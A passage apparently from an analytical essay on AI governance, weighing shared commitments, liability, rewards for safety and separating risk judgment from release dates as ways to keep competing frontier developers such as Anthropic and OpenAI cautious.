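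**Shared commitments** act on the same link without a regulator. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 employees of leading developers signed an open letter in August 2026 supporting the ability to slow AI development, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass humans. These events suggest that developers respond to each other's caution as well as releases, although proposing limits is much easier than delaying a release.

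A commitment that depends on rivals may never take effect. If two companies each promise to be strict once they have strong evidence that the other is strict, both can keep their promise and remain lax. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, so that rivals can believe what they are told. He also warned that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's broken promises to make later agreements between developers, and with governments, harder to reach.

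**Liability** changes who pays for the harm. In the example, the developer would stop gaining from the looser cap if it expected to pay at least $68 billion of the $100 billion, since half a percentage point of $68 billion is $340 million. A large developer might be able to pay that much, as Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market listing alone. But no company can pay for many trillions of dollars in damage, and no court could award damages after a catastrophe that destroyed the legal system. Liability is therefore most useful for serious accidents and least useful for the extreme risks that these thresholds mainly address. It also requires victims to show which developer's model caused the harm.

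**Rewards for safety** change the target. Amodei hopes that companies will compete to be the safest, which would give them a competitive reason to be cautious. Customers and recruits can help if they can tell which company is safer. But a company can meet a rank target for safety just by being safer than the others, so the safest developer may still be dangerous if all of them are far below an acceptable standard.

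**Separating the threshold from the release date** means that the developer keeps its release target, but the person who judges the risk is not responsible for meeting it. NASA's contractor did the opposite on the night before the Challenger launch, when an executive asked the head of engineering to think like a manager. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The separation is only partial, because the chief executive also answers to investors for how the company does against its rivals.

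Mowshowitz counts these points of approval among the most important parts of the new policy, but he notes that Anthropic can change the policy at any time and concludes that it depends mainly on trust. The company has strengthened the outside checks a little since February. In April it gave the Trust the power to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewer. Reviewers have 30 days to comment and may publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a release.
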